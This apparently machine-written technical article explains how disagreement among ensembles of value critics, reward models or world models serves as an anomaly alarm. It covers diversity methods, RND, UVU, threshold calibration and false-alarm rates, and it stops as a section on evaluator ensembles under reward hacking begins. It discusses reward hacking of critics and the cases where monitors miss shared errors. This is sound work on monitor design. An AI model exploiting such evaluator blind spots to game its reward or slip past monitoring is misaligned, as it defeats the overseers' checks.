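# Disagreement between learned value estimates as an anomaly detector

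## What a disagreement alarm is and what it is meant to catch

A disagreement alarm is a monitoring method in machine learning. Engineers train several models to estimate the same quantity, compare their estimates on each new input, and treat a large spread as a warning. Much of the method's appeal is that it can work without a list of past failures, since the most important failures are often ones nobody has recorded.

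A delivery robot might choose its movements using five critics, which are neural networks that each predict how much reward the robot will collect from now on. Reward is the number its designers use to score progress. In a corridor the robot knows well, the critics' predictions for driving forward are 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1. In a glass-walled lobby unlike anything in its training, they are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. The average is 8 in both places, so a robot that used only the average would drive forward in both. The variance, which is the mean squared distance from the average, is 0.004 in the corridor and 18 in the lobby. An alarm with a threshold between those two values would go off in the lobby but not in the corridor.

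The robot is invented, but Bohlinger and Peters (2026) report a similar case in *Shape Your Body*. They trained three critics, which were separate output branches, or "heads", on a shared network, to predict how well a simulated walking robot would perform given the masses, motors and dimensions of its body. They then moved the body design increasingly far in the direction their search had found. For one humanoid, the reward earned in simulation fell from 30.6 at three times the original step to 4.4 at five times. The average predicted value, which is on a different scale, fell only from 5.48 to 5.03, while the spread between the critics rose eightfold, from 0.02 to 0.16.

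So the signal exists, but it is less clear how reliably a wide spread between the estimates indicates trouble, or how much reassurance a narrow spread should give.

### Terms

The critics' predictions are *value estimates*. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, defines the value of a state as the expected return, or total future reward, starting from that state. A *reward model* does a related but narrower job. It scores how good an output or outcome is, and is usually trained on human preferences. For example, given two summaries of a news story, it should give the higher score to the one people would choose.

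Several models trained for the same task form an *ensemble*, and each model is a *member*. The robot's five critics are an ensemble. They differ because, for example, each started training from different random weights. The variance of the critics' outputs is one possible *disagreement score*.

A wide spread is supposed to indicate *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from too little relevant data. For example, the robot has never encountered a glass wall, and a week of driving past glass walls would help. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness that no amount of data removes, such as whether a stranger in the corridor will step left or right. The two are harder to separate in practice than these definitions suggest. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses variance across critics as a measure of epistemic uncertainty,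 but notes that variance alone cannot distinguish irreducible noise from a real change in the inputs.

Such a change is a *distribution shift*, which means that the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained on, as when a robot trained in daylight works at night. An input from outside the training range is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

### How a value differs from a label

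Much of the research on ensembles concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, and its results do not carry over to values unchanged. A photograph of a cat has the label "cat" on the first day of training and on the last, and a person can check the answer at a glance. A value is a number on a continuous scale that sums up a future which has not happened yet. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, define the value of taking action a in state s as

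Q(s, a) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The r terms are the rewards at successive steps. E is the average over the ways events may unfold if the agent follows its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nobody can hand the network that sum in advance. It learns from a substitute:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The training target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. That estimate comes from a slightly older copy of the same network, so the target moves as training changes the network. *Stop Regressing* (2024), which tests whether value functions learn better through classification, calls this instability inherent to value-based reinforcement learning and notes that the targets often grow as the policy improves.

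In the network that Osband and colleagues built, each head learns from its own moving target, and they suggest that small initial differences may grow as each head refits to its own estimates. Some of the spread that an alarm measures may therefore reflect the critics' training history more than the current input. Values also have no natural unit, whereas a classifier's probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Doubling every reward doubles every value and quadruples the variance between critics without changing what the robot knows.

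The contrast has exceptions. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) trained value functions for robot skills that last a single step and earn a reward of either 0 or 1. Such a value function is effectively a success-or-failure classifier with a fixed target, and is an unusually easy case for an ensemble.

### Three kinds of trouble

Engineers want the alarm to catch distribution shift, faulty sensors and misbehaviour. These can occur together, but any of them can also occur alone.

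Agia's robot is a clear example of distribution shift. A language model planned the robot's actions and sometimes proposed one that made no sense, such as picking up the table. The robot's value functions had not been trained on such requests and gave some of them wrongly high values, so the planner selected them. Agia gave each skill eight value functions and found that the variance among their estimates was about ten times larger on 100,000 deliberately invalid requests than on training data, which left room for a threshold between the two.

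A sensor fault can make the readings wrong even when nothing unusual is happening in the world. Only some faults produce readings that look strange. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, inject both kinds into records of a simulated lunar lander. One fault sets random readings to zero, which gives combinations the lander would almost never produce. Another replaces the current reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed reading is a real past state of the craft, so it looks familiar on its own.

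Misbehaviour means that the system does something its designers would not endorse, and it can happen with ordinary inputs and working sensors. The usual example is reward hacking, which is getting a high score from an evaluator in a way the designers did not intend. Something similar happened in the robot-design experiment when Bohlinger and Peters let their search maximise the critics' average without any penalty for straying from the reference body. Over 50 iterations, the predicted value for a four-legged robot rose from 2.4 to 6.2 while the reward it actually earned fell from 27.6 to 8.7. With the penalty, the reward rose to 41.8. Random designs equally far from the reference body did not show the same overestimation, and Bohlinger and Peters attribute it to the search having found particular regions where the critics were wrong. Here the optimisation itself caused the distribution shift,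 so the misbehaviour coincided with unfamiliar inputs, which helps a disagreement alarm. There is no general reason to expect this, because a system that has learned the wrong goal can pursue it in familiar surroundings.

### Novel is not the same as wrong

These differences reflect a disagreement about what a monitor is for. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge monitors by whether they discard incorrect predictions, not by whether they recognise unfamiliar inputs. They call an input that the model handles badly "out-of-model-scope". Their experiments on image data indicate that comparing monitors by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs does not identify the one that catches errors best.

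*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a model may handle some inputs from outside its training range well and fail on some from inside it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that classifiers are rarely perfect even on their own training data, so they usually get some familiar inputs wrong.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports a case in which disagreement fell while prediction error rose. Its ensemble has three models that predict the next state of a simulated scene in which a robot pushes a block, so it forecasts physics rather than value. A change of lighting, which left the physics untouched, raised disagreement by 13%. A slippery floor multiplied the error in the block's predicted position by 2.79 but lowered disagreement by 23%. The paper explains the result with the standard distinction between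 *covariate shift* and *concept shift*. The lighting change is a covariate shift because it alters what the inputs look like. The slippery floor is a concept shift because the inputs look much as before, but the same push now moves the block differently. Since the inputs looked so similar, there was little to make the models' predictions diverge.

The error-based view seems better for safety, since operators care about novelty mainly as a clue to error. But it is harder to apply to value estimates, because their error can be measured only after the future rewards arrive, whereas a person can label a misclassified photograph immediately. Engineers can test for novelty without waiting for those rewards, which probably explains why so much of the evidence on value ensembles concerns novelty.

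### Four outcomes

If the alarm is meant to catch errors, each use has four possible outcomes, because the alarm either fires or doesn't, and the combined answer, such as the average of the members' estimates, is either right or wrong. A continuous value counts as right if it is close enough for the decision at hand.

| | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Members disagree** | False alarm | True alarm |
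| **Members agree** | Justified silence | Missed error |

The robot designs of Bohlinger and Peters fill three of the cells. At the design their search found for the four-legged robot, the critics' spread was 0.01 and the robot walked well. With a design change twice as large, the spread was 0.12 and the robot walked slightly better, so an alarm tuned to the first figure would have gone off falsely. The humanoid collapsed at a spread of 0.16, hardly more than the harmless 0.12. Each robot had its own critics, so each could have its own threshold, but the humanoid's spread gave little warning. Just before the collapse it was 0.02, lower than the 0.04 at the four-legged robot's reference design, where nothing was wrong.

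The remaining cell, agreement on a wrong answer, is the dangerous one because it looks the same to an operator as agreement on a right answer. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which every possible answer was wrong. The networks generally disagreed more on letters that looked unlike the training digits, and they agreed most on the letter "I", which resembles a 1.

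Separately built models can also share errors. *FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen models as judges of whether a robot had completed its task. Their mistakes mostly fell on different samples, and for an average pair, shared errors made up 28% of all the errors either model made. But eleven of the thirteen misjudged the same 59 samples, so a committee of those eleven would have been unanimously wrong on them. An error that all members share leaves their spread unchanged, so lowering the threshold does not catch it.

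### Measuring a detector

An alarm at a given threshold is described by its *true positive rate*, the share of real anomalies that set it off, and its *false positive rate*, the share of normal cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower them, so one means little without the other. The alarm that Khan and Šiljak tested flagged 2% of runs on the slippery floor and 5% of runs in which nothing had changed, so it detected the slippery floor less often than an alarm that went off at random in 5% of runs would have.

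Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal cases.

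In the lunar-lander tests of Mittag and colleagues, disagreement between models that predict the craft's next state had an average AUROC of 0.720 over nine kinds of anomaly, ranking fourth among eight detectors. Scores varied widely by anomaly. The best detector for zeroed readings reached 0.998, while the best for delayed readings reached only 0.697. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar range for ensembles on two small control tasks. Across many altered versions of each task, the best result was 0.993 for balancing a pole on a cart, with the pole at four times its normal length, and 0.619 for swinging up a pendulum. Typical performance was lower.

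An alarm with a good AUROC can still perform poorly when anomalies are rare. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions, ten of them in anomalous situations, and the alarm has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches nine of the ten anomalies but also raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is genuine. The AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common anomalies are. Because anomalies are often the minority, Mittag and colleagues recommend also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are genuine.

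### Where the idea came from

Early work on disagreement used it to choose which examples a teacher should label, not to raise alarms. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trained a committee of learners on the same data, then asked the teacher to label an input that half the committee classified as positive and half as negative. With a large committee, each such question yields close to one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give. In the simple problems the paper analysed, error fell exponentially with the number of questions, but much more slowly when the examples were chosen at random.

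Two conditions made disagreement so informative there. Seung and colleagues assumed that the learners could represent the true rule perfectly, so the range of remaining disagreement contained the right answer. A teacher was also available to resolve each disagreement. A robot in an unfamiliar lobby cannot rely on either condition.

In 2016, Osband and colleagues applied the idea to value estimates with bootstrapped value networks, again for another purpose. They used disagreement to encourage exploration, whereas an alarm uses it to signal that the agent should stop. Their network had ten heads, and at the start of each game the agent picked one at random and followed it to the end, so it tried different things where the heads differed. It reached human-level scores on Atari games about 30% faster on average than a standard agent.

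Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles the same year, as a way to estimate uncertainty, and presented them at the NeurIPS conference in 2017. The method trains about five networks on all the data, from different random starting weights and with the examples in different orders, and combines their predictions. Uncertainty rose on unfamiliar classes of image, as it should. On a small regression problem, they also tested a common shortcut, which is to train five networks to output single numbers and use the variance between them as the measure of uncertainty. This gave worse estimates of uncertainty than their own method, which trains the networks to predict their own variance. Most disagreement alarms on critics still rely on the shortcut.

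Researchers soon went from using disagreement for exploration to using it as an alarm. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid from left to right, then swapped the start and the goal so that it met states it had never seen. With ten value heads, the spread was higher in the mirrored grid throughout training, and they proposed a threshold based on the lower spread in the original grid. They also tried dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of a single network, but at some points in training it gave higher uncertainty in the original grid than in the mirrored one.

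## How the disagreement score is built and turned into an alarm

Models trained on the same data may agree on every input, so engineers have to introduce differences between them. They then have to combine the models' outputs into a single disagreement score and decide how high that score must be to trigger the alarm. A mistake at any of these steps can cause the alarm to never go off or to go off constantly.

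### Making the members differ

The simplest way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to start training each neural network from different random weights. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues point out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) that this approach fails completely for linear regression. The training error there has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any start, so every member would give the same answer. A neural network's error has many low points, so members that start with different weights usually end with different ones. In the paper's classification tests, an ensemble of networks that differed only in their starting weights did better than a single network, and bootstrapping and random priors improved the ensemble significantly further.

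*Bootstrapping* gives each member a different sample of the training data. With critics, engineers usually do this through a random mask, which independently includes each recorded step in each critic's training data with probability p. At p = 1, every critic trains on every step. How much the mask matters is unclear. In 2016, Osband and colleagues found that their Atari agent did about equally well at any p, which they called strange, and chose 1 to save computation. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) used 0.5 in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dwaracherla and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Bootstrapping helps when some inputs are much noisier than others, relative to the effect the model has to learn, and adds little when the noise is even and the engineers have tuned the random priors well.

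Bootstrapping is also limited to reshuffling variation already in the data. If a robot has received no reward so far, every bootstrap sample contains only zero rewards, and all the critics may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the robot has never visited.

*Random priors* are the remedy that the 2018 paper proposes for this case. Each member k is the sum of two networks:

Qₖ(x) = fₖ(x) + pₖ(x)

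The prior network pₖ has fixed random weights. Training adjusts only fₖ, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Suppose the correct value in a familiar corridor is 8, and two priors output 3 and −2 there. Training brings the adjustable parts to 5 and 10, so both sums are 8. In an unfamiliar lobby, the same priors might output −4 and 6. The adjustable parts haven't been trained to compensate there, so the sums will probably differ. Osband and colleagues prove that combining priors with noisy copies of the data yields exact samples from the Bayesian posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. The posterior describes which answers remain plausible given the prior and the data.

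The random-prior method also gives each critic its own training target, a precaution that classifiers do not need. If a state A always leads to a state B with no reward on the way, the value of A is the discounted value of B, so critics that disagree about B should also disagree about A. This happens only if each critic trains on its own estimate for B. If they all trained on a common target, such as their average, they would converge on the same value for A, and the disagreement about B would disappear one step before the robot got there.

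Engineers who cannot run several networks sometimes use *Monte Carlo dropout*, which takes the variance over many dropout runs of one network on the same input. Its weakness is that this variance need not shrink as the network gets more data. Osband and colleagues prove that copying the dataset any number of times leaves the variance unchanged. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that a fixed dropout rate does not reflect how much data the network has had. A variant called concrete dropout learns the rate during training, but Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) found in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it still failed to detect unfamiliar situations reliably.

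A more common way to save computation is to give the members separate heads on shared early layers, called the *trunk*. Osband and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that sharing lowers diversity, and *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors With Noise* (2022) argues that the heads' predictions will eventually become similar or even identical. In the extreme case, the trunk is frozen and no longer trains. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that the heads then receive the same features, labels and training objective, which can push them toward the same decisions even when their weights differ. It proposes training the heads to disagree away from normal data. A shared trunk can also hide an anomaly from every head. If it produces the same features for a glass wall as for an open corridor, the heads cannot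 detect the wall, however diverse they are.

Reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained language model, which acts much like a shared trunk. Designers can get more variety by starting from separate pretraining runs, but this takes far more compute. They can also vary the design of the members. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined critics that represent the distribution of future rewards in structurally different ways. Small ensembles of this kind explored difficult environments better than larger ensembles whose members shared one design, which suggests that engineers should not judge an ensemble by its size alone.

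### Why members separate away from the data

The theory of very wide neural networks gives an exact account of why members agree on their training data and differ elsewhere. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, set out the result, which builds on earlier work by Jacot, Lee and others. In the limit of infinite width, a fully trained network's output at an input x is

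f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

X stands for the training inputs and Y for their targets. f₀ is the network's random output before training. Θ, the *neural tangent kernel*, measures the similarity of two inputs by how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other.

With a single training input x₁ and target y, the formula reduces to f(x) = f₀(x) + w(x)(y − f₀(x₁)). The weight w(x) is 1 at the training input and 0 at an input where training on x₁ does not change the output. Suppose the target is 8, and two members initially output 2 and 4 at the training input. Training corrects them by 6 and 4, so both now output 8. At another input, they initially output 1 and 5. If the weight there is 0, they stay at 1 and 5. If it is 0.5, they move by half their corrections, to 4 and 7. In both cases they still disagree because training has not fully overwritten their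 random starting functions.

With suitable starting functions, the variance across infinitely many members is

V(x) = Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

The first term is the spread before training, and the second is the part that the data removed. The targets Y appear in neither term, so in this idealised case the spread depends only on where the training inputs lie and would be the same if every label were wrong. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding formula for critics that learn from their own moving targets, and the rewards drop out of that variance too. Real networks have finite width and learn features from their labels, so in practice the labels can affect the spread. But the formula is a good reason to treat disagreement primarily as a measure of missing data, and only indirectly as a measure of error.

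The same theory also shows how far one can trust results about shared trunks. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that heads on a shared trunk are statistically independent at infinite width. They attribute this to the fact that such networks do not learn features. Practical networks do, so their heads depend on the same learned features.

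### When the spread collapses

Fully separate networks can also end up agreeing. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks that make predictions from connected data, such as readings from traffic sensors along a road system. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, so an alarm based on their disagreement would have had very little to measure. They continued to agree under covariate shift, where their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 3%.

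Size may also reduce disagreement. Kirsch (2024) explains in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that two large ensembles will agree closely even if the members inside each one disagree, because the average of M independent estimates has only 1/M of the variance of a single estimate. Kirsch grouped 24 classifiers for photographs of animals and vehicles as 24 single models, as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less, and the AUROC of their disagreement for detecting photographs of house numbers fell. The drop was modest, but Kirsch judged it large enough to separate the best detection methods from simple baselines.

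Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles. In ten-member ensembles of digit classifiers, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. Kirsch then searched inside one wide network for ten sub-networks that each still classified digits well but used different weights, and these recovered much of the missing disagreement. Kirsch says this result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it.

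It is less clear that the collapse makes detection worse. On the digit task, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, even though their scores for both had shrunk. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the shrinkage did not disrupt. A fixed threshold depends on their size, so an engineer who replaced narrow networks with wide ones and kept the old threshold might never get another alarm. However, Kirsch cites an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which similar ensembles trained on colour photographs became significantly worse detectors as they widened.

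Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks. According to Kirsch, all starting weights in that theory lead to the same function, and disagreement vanishes. The formulas above do not support that claim. All members share the same kernel Θ, but each keeps its own starting function f₀ wherever the data do not overwrite it, so V(x) stays above zero away from the data. The experimental results do not depend on the theoretical link, but they do not imply that disagreement must vanish as models grow.

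### From several estimates to one score

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a half-open door, and its five critics estimate the value of driving through as 6, 7, 8, 9 and 15. The mean is 9. The differences from the mean are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6, their squares are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36, and the variance is 50/5 = 10. Statisticians often divide by four instead, which gives 12.5, because dividing by five tends to underestimate the variance of the population the sample came from.

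One critic contributes 36 of the 50. Squaring gives outliers a lot of influence, so a single critic, such as a badly trained one, can set off the alarm by itself. That is a fault only if the outlier is wrong. An engineer who wants only broad disagreement to count can instead use the median distance from the median estimate, which is less sensitive to outliers and equals 1 here.

The fifth critic might also be on a different scale. Suppose that on ordinary, held-out states it gives values about 6 higher than the others. After subtracting this offset, the five estimates are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9, and the variance falls from 10 to 1.36, so most of the original score came from the offset rather than the door. The problem is worse for reward models trained on comparisons between two answers. Adding a constant to all of such a model's scores changes none of its comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary.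 The usual correction is to subtract each member's mean on a calibration set and divide by its standard deviation there. This makes the members comparable, but it also magnifies the noise of a member whose scores barely vary.

A small ensemble gives a noisy score even when every member is sound. In the infinite-width theory, Zanger and colleagues show that the measured variance of K + 1 members follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, which has a long upper tail. Many reinforcement-learning systems train only two critics. On inputs where the true variance is large, the measured variance of two critics will by chance fall below a tenth of the true variance about 25% of the time. With five critics, that happens less than 2% of the time. The sampling error also persists from one step to the next, because the same critics are evaluating nearly the same input, so waiting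 a moment does not help much.

If the members output class probabilities instead of values, the standard score is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the choice of member, which Kirsch writes as

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure in bits of how undecided a set of probabilities is. Take ten models that predict whether a robot's grasp will succeed. If all ten give a 50% chance, they agree that the outcome is uncertain. The average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0. If five give a 100% chance and five give 0%, the average is again 50%, but each individual prediction has zero entropy, so the score is 1 bit. The average alone would not distinguish these cases. Variance across critics that each output a single number cannot distinguish them either, because their outputs do not include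 an estimate of how random the outcome is.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Ten separate critics take about ten times as much compute to train and run as one, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same score with less.

*Random network distillation*, or RND, uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to copy the first one's outputs on the training inputs. The copy tends to be worse on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so the squared copying error serves as the score. RND can work even though the random network has nothing to do with the task, because the variance formula shows that an ensemble's spread does not depend on the targets either. Zanger, Wu and colleagues prove that, at infinite width, half the squared error of an RND model with K heads has the same distribution as the variance of K + 1 separately trained networks.

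That equivalence applies to ordinary prediction, but RND has a serious limitation for values because it measures only whether the current input is familiar. For example, a robot may have plenty of data on a corridor but none on the staircase at the end of it. If its policy leads down the stairs, the value of entering the corridor is highly uncertain, yet RND gives the corridor a low score.

*Universal value-function uncertainties*, or UVU, closes this gap by turning the copying exercise into a value-learning problem. It keeps the fixed random network g and invents a reward for each recorded step:

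r = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

These rewards are constructed so that g is a correct value function. A second network is then trained to estimate it in the usual way, from the reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next step. If the data cover everything the policy will do, the second network can recover g. If the data stop at the top of the stairs, the network can satisfy its training objective perfectly and still differ from g, and the difference extends back along the corridor.

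Zanger and colleagues tested UVU on a task in which an agent must walk to a door of a given colour in a small grid. The training data came from an expert that systematically failed at some tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before starting, each agent could reject some of the colours based on its uncertainty. Its score was the average reward on the tasks it then attempted.

| Basis for rejecting tasks | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
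|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the 35-member ensemble with a single many-headed model. Plain RND did worse than choosing at random, presumably because almost every starting position was familiar and the uncertainty was about what would happen later. An ensemble of three was clearly too small, and going from 15 to 35 members helped more on the larger grid. The task tests how well a method ranks uncertainty, so the results don't show whether a fixed threshold would have worked.

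*Contextual similarity distillation* estimates the ensemble variance directly. The second term of V(x) takes the most computation because it requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training example. But that term is also the answer to an ordinary regression problem in which each training input's label is its similarity to x. The method trains one network to solve this problem for any x. On small image datasets of digits, letters, clothing and Japanese characters, Zanger and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.966 for detecting images from a different dataset or altered versions of familiar ones. RND reached 0.944, ensembles of 15 and 3 reached 0.940 and 0.923, and dropout reached 0.857. The method may have beaten the ensembles because it estimates the variance of an infinite ensemble, which has no sampling noise. Adding unlabelled images from the test datasets raised its AUROC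 to 0.986, but engineers guarding against unknown conditions will not have such images.

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, built an ensemble from components that many agents already have. A model-based agent learns a value function and a *world model*, which predicts the next state and reward, so it can estimate the value of its current state in several ways. It can use the value function directly, or imagine one step ahead and add the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted state, or imagine two steps, and so on. Suppose the value function gives 8 for the current state, and the world model predicts a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the one-step estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Filos and colleagues call the set of estimates an *implicit value ensemble* and use its standard deviation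 as the score.

If the world model and the value function were both correct, all these estimates would be equal, so a wide spread proves that at least one of the two is wrong. But the estimates can also agree when both are wrong. Dreamer, one of the agents that Filos and colleagues used, learns its value function entirely from episodes imagined by its world model, which pushes the two toward consistency. If the world model is mistaken about the stairs, the value function will learn the same mistake, and the estimates may agree.

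### Setting the threshold

The disagreement score triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. In a 2020 paper, Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed a simple rule for critics, which sets the threshold one standard deviation above the mean disagreement on all the training data. They offered it as a first solution and noted that more complex rules were possible.

The rule produces many false alarms. If normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution, 15.9% of them lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the rule raises about 160 false alarms per 1,000 normal steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would average about 1.6 per second.

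Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduces false alarms, but by less than a Gaussian calculation predicts, because variances are not Gaussian. If scores from five critics follow the chi-squared distribution described above, with the same true variance on every normal input, the one-standard-deviation rule gives about 145 false alarms per 1,000, close to the Gaussian figure. The three-standard-deviation rule gives about 14, roughly ten times the Gaussian figure of 1.3. The Gaussian assumption does little harm in the middle of the distribution but fails in the upper tail, where a usable threshold has to be.

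Engineers can set the threshold more safely by counting: they record scores on normal data and choose a value that the desired share of those scores exceeds. The data should be *held out*, meaning that no member trained on them, because members fit their own training examples unusually closely and a threshold based on those examples will be too low.

*Conformal calibration* uses this counting to guarantee a chosen maximum false-alarm rate α. It sorts n held-out normal scores and sets the threshold at the score whose rank from the bottom is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scores and α = 1%, that is the 990th. A new normal score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible ranks among the old ones, and only ten of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This holds regardless of the distribution's shape.

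The conformal guarantee requires the new score to come from the same conditions as the old ones, with no special order among them. Consecutive steps of one journey break this condition, since a robot that is slightly uncertain now will probably be slightly uncertain a tenth of a second later. One solution is to calibrate on whole journeys, using the highest score from each, so that the guarantee applies per journey, but this takes much more data. Mittag and colleagues fitted their lunar-lander detectors on 30 normal flights. With that many, the lowest false-alarm rate the conformal rule could guarantee is 1 in 31 flights, or about 3%. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a score unrelated to danger would satisfy it.

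Scores can also drift when nothing is wrong. In the lander tests, Mittag and colleagues compared scores from the early and late parts of normal flights. For disagreement and several other detectors, late scores tended to be higher than early ones, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 would mean no drift. A single threshold for the whole flight would then be too lax at the start and too strict at the end, so calibrating each phase separately may be better.

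A very cautious threshold can delay the alarm. The detector with the best average AUROC in those tests, 0.874, measured the error in an ensemble's predictions of the next state. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. Faults began with 334 steps of the flight left, and the detector took 272 steps on average to sound the alarm. When the fault exaggerated every movement of the craft, the detector's AUROC was 0.927, but its average delay was 297 steps. Faulty steps generally scored higher than normal ones, but few scored above the threshold. Plain ensemble disagreement was worse at separating faulty steps from normal ones but sounded the alarm after 132 steps on average. These averages count a flight with no alarm as a delay of 334 steps.

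### Adding up weak evidence

A fault may raise the score only slightly but keep it raised. The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, detects such changes by keeping a running total:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the score at step t, ν is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the alarm for a later fault.

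Suppose the normal average is 1, the allowance is 0.5, and a dirty sensor raises the score to 2. An alarm that fires only when a single score exceeds 3 will never go off. The running total, however, grows by 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per step and reaches the alarm level of 4 after eight steps. An isolated score of 4 does not trigger this alarm because it adds only 2.5 to the total, which normal scores then bring back to zero in five steps.

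The method is sensible for slow changes, but in the lander tests it came last of the eight detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.495. It was not the best even for gradual drift, the fault it should suit most. Mittag and colleagues applied it to other measures of deviation, not ensemble disagreement, so the result does not rule out a better version. Any version would probably struggle with the normal drift in scores, because a running total accumulates harmless drift as readily as a fault.

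### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Even a well-calibrated threshold can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare, as in the earlier example of a robot making 10,000 decisions. The general formula is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of steps that are anomalous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. For that robot, with one anomaly per 1,000 steps, 90% detection and 5% false positives, the precision is 1.8%. Under the mean-plus-one-standard-deviation rule, with the same detection rate, the figure would be about 0.6%.

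Even a perfect detection rate would raise the precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or about one normal step in 1,100. A conformal threshold that guarantees this rate requires at least about 1,100 independent normal scores, and it would miss many of the anomalies that a lower threshold catches.

The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the threshold. If an alarm only slows a robot down for a second, dozens of false alarms for each real one may be tolerable, but a person who has to investigate every alarm will soon start ignoring them. The lander results suggest that catching nearly every anomaly would produce a very large number of false alarms. When Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for ensemble disagreement low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps, it also flagged an average of 64% of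 normal ones. At one anomaly per 1,000 steps, about one alarm in 680 would be real.

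## Which errors disagreement can reveal and which it cannot

Even a well-chosen threshold cannot catch an error that leaves the disagreement score unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) identifies these errors. The paper covers panels of reward models and language models that score candidate answers to a prompt, but its algebra applies to any ensemble whose members estimate the same number, including the delivery robot's critics.

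### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab write the score that member j gives to answer a as

scoreⱼ(a) = q(a) + bⱼ + eⱼ(a)

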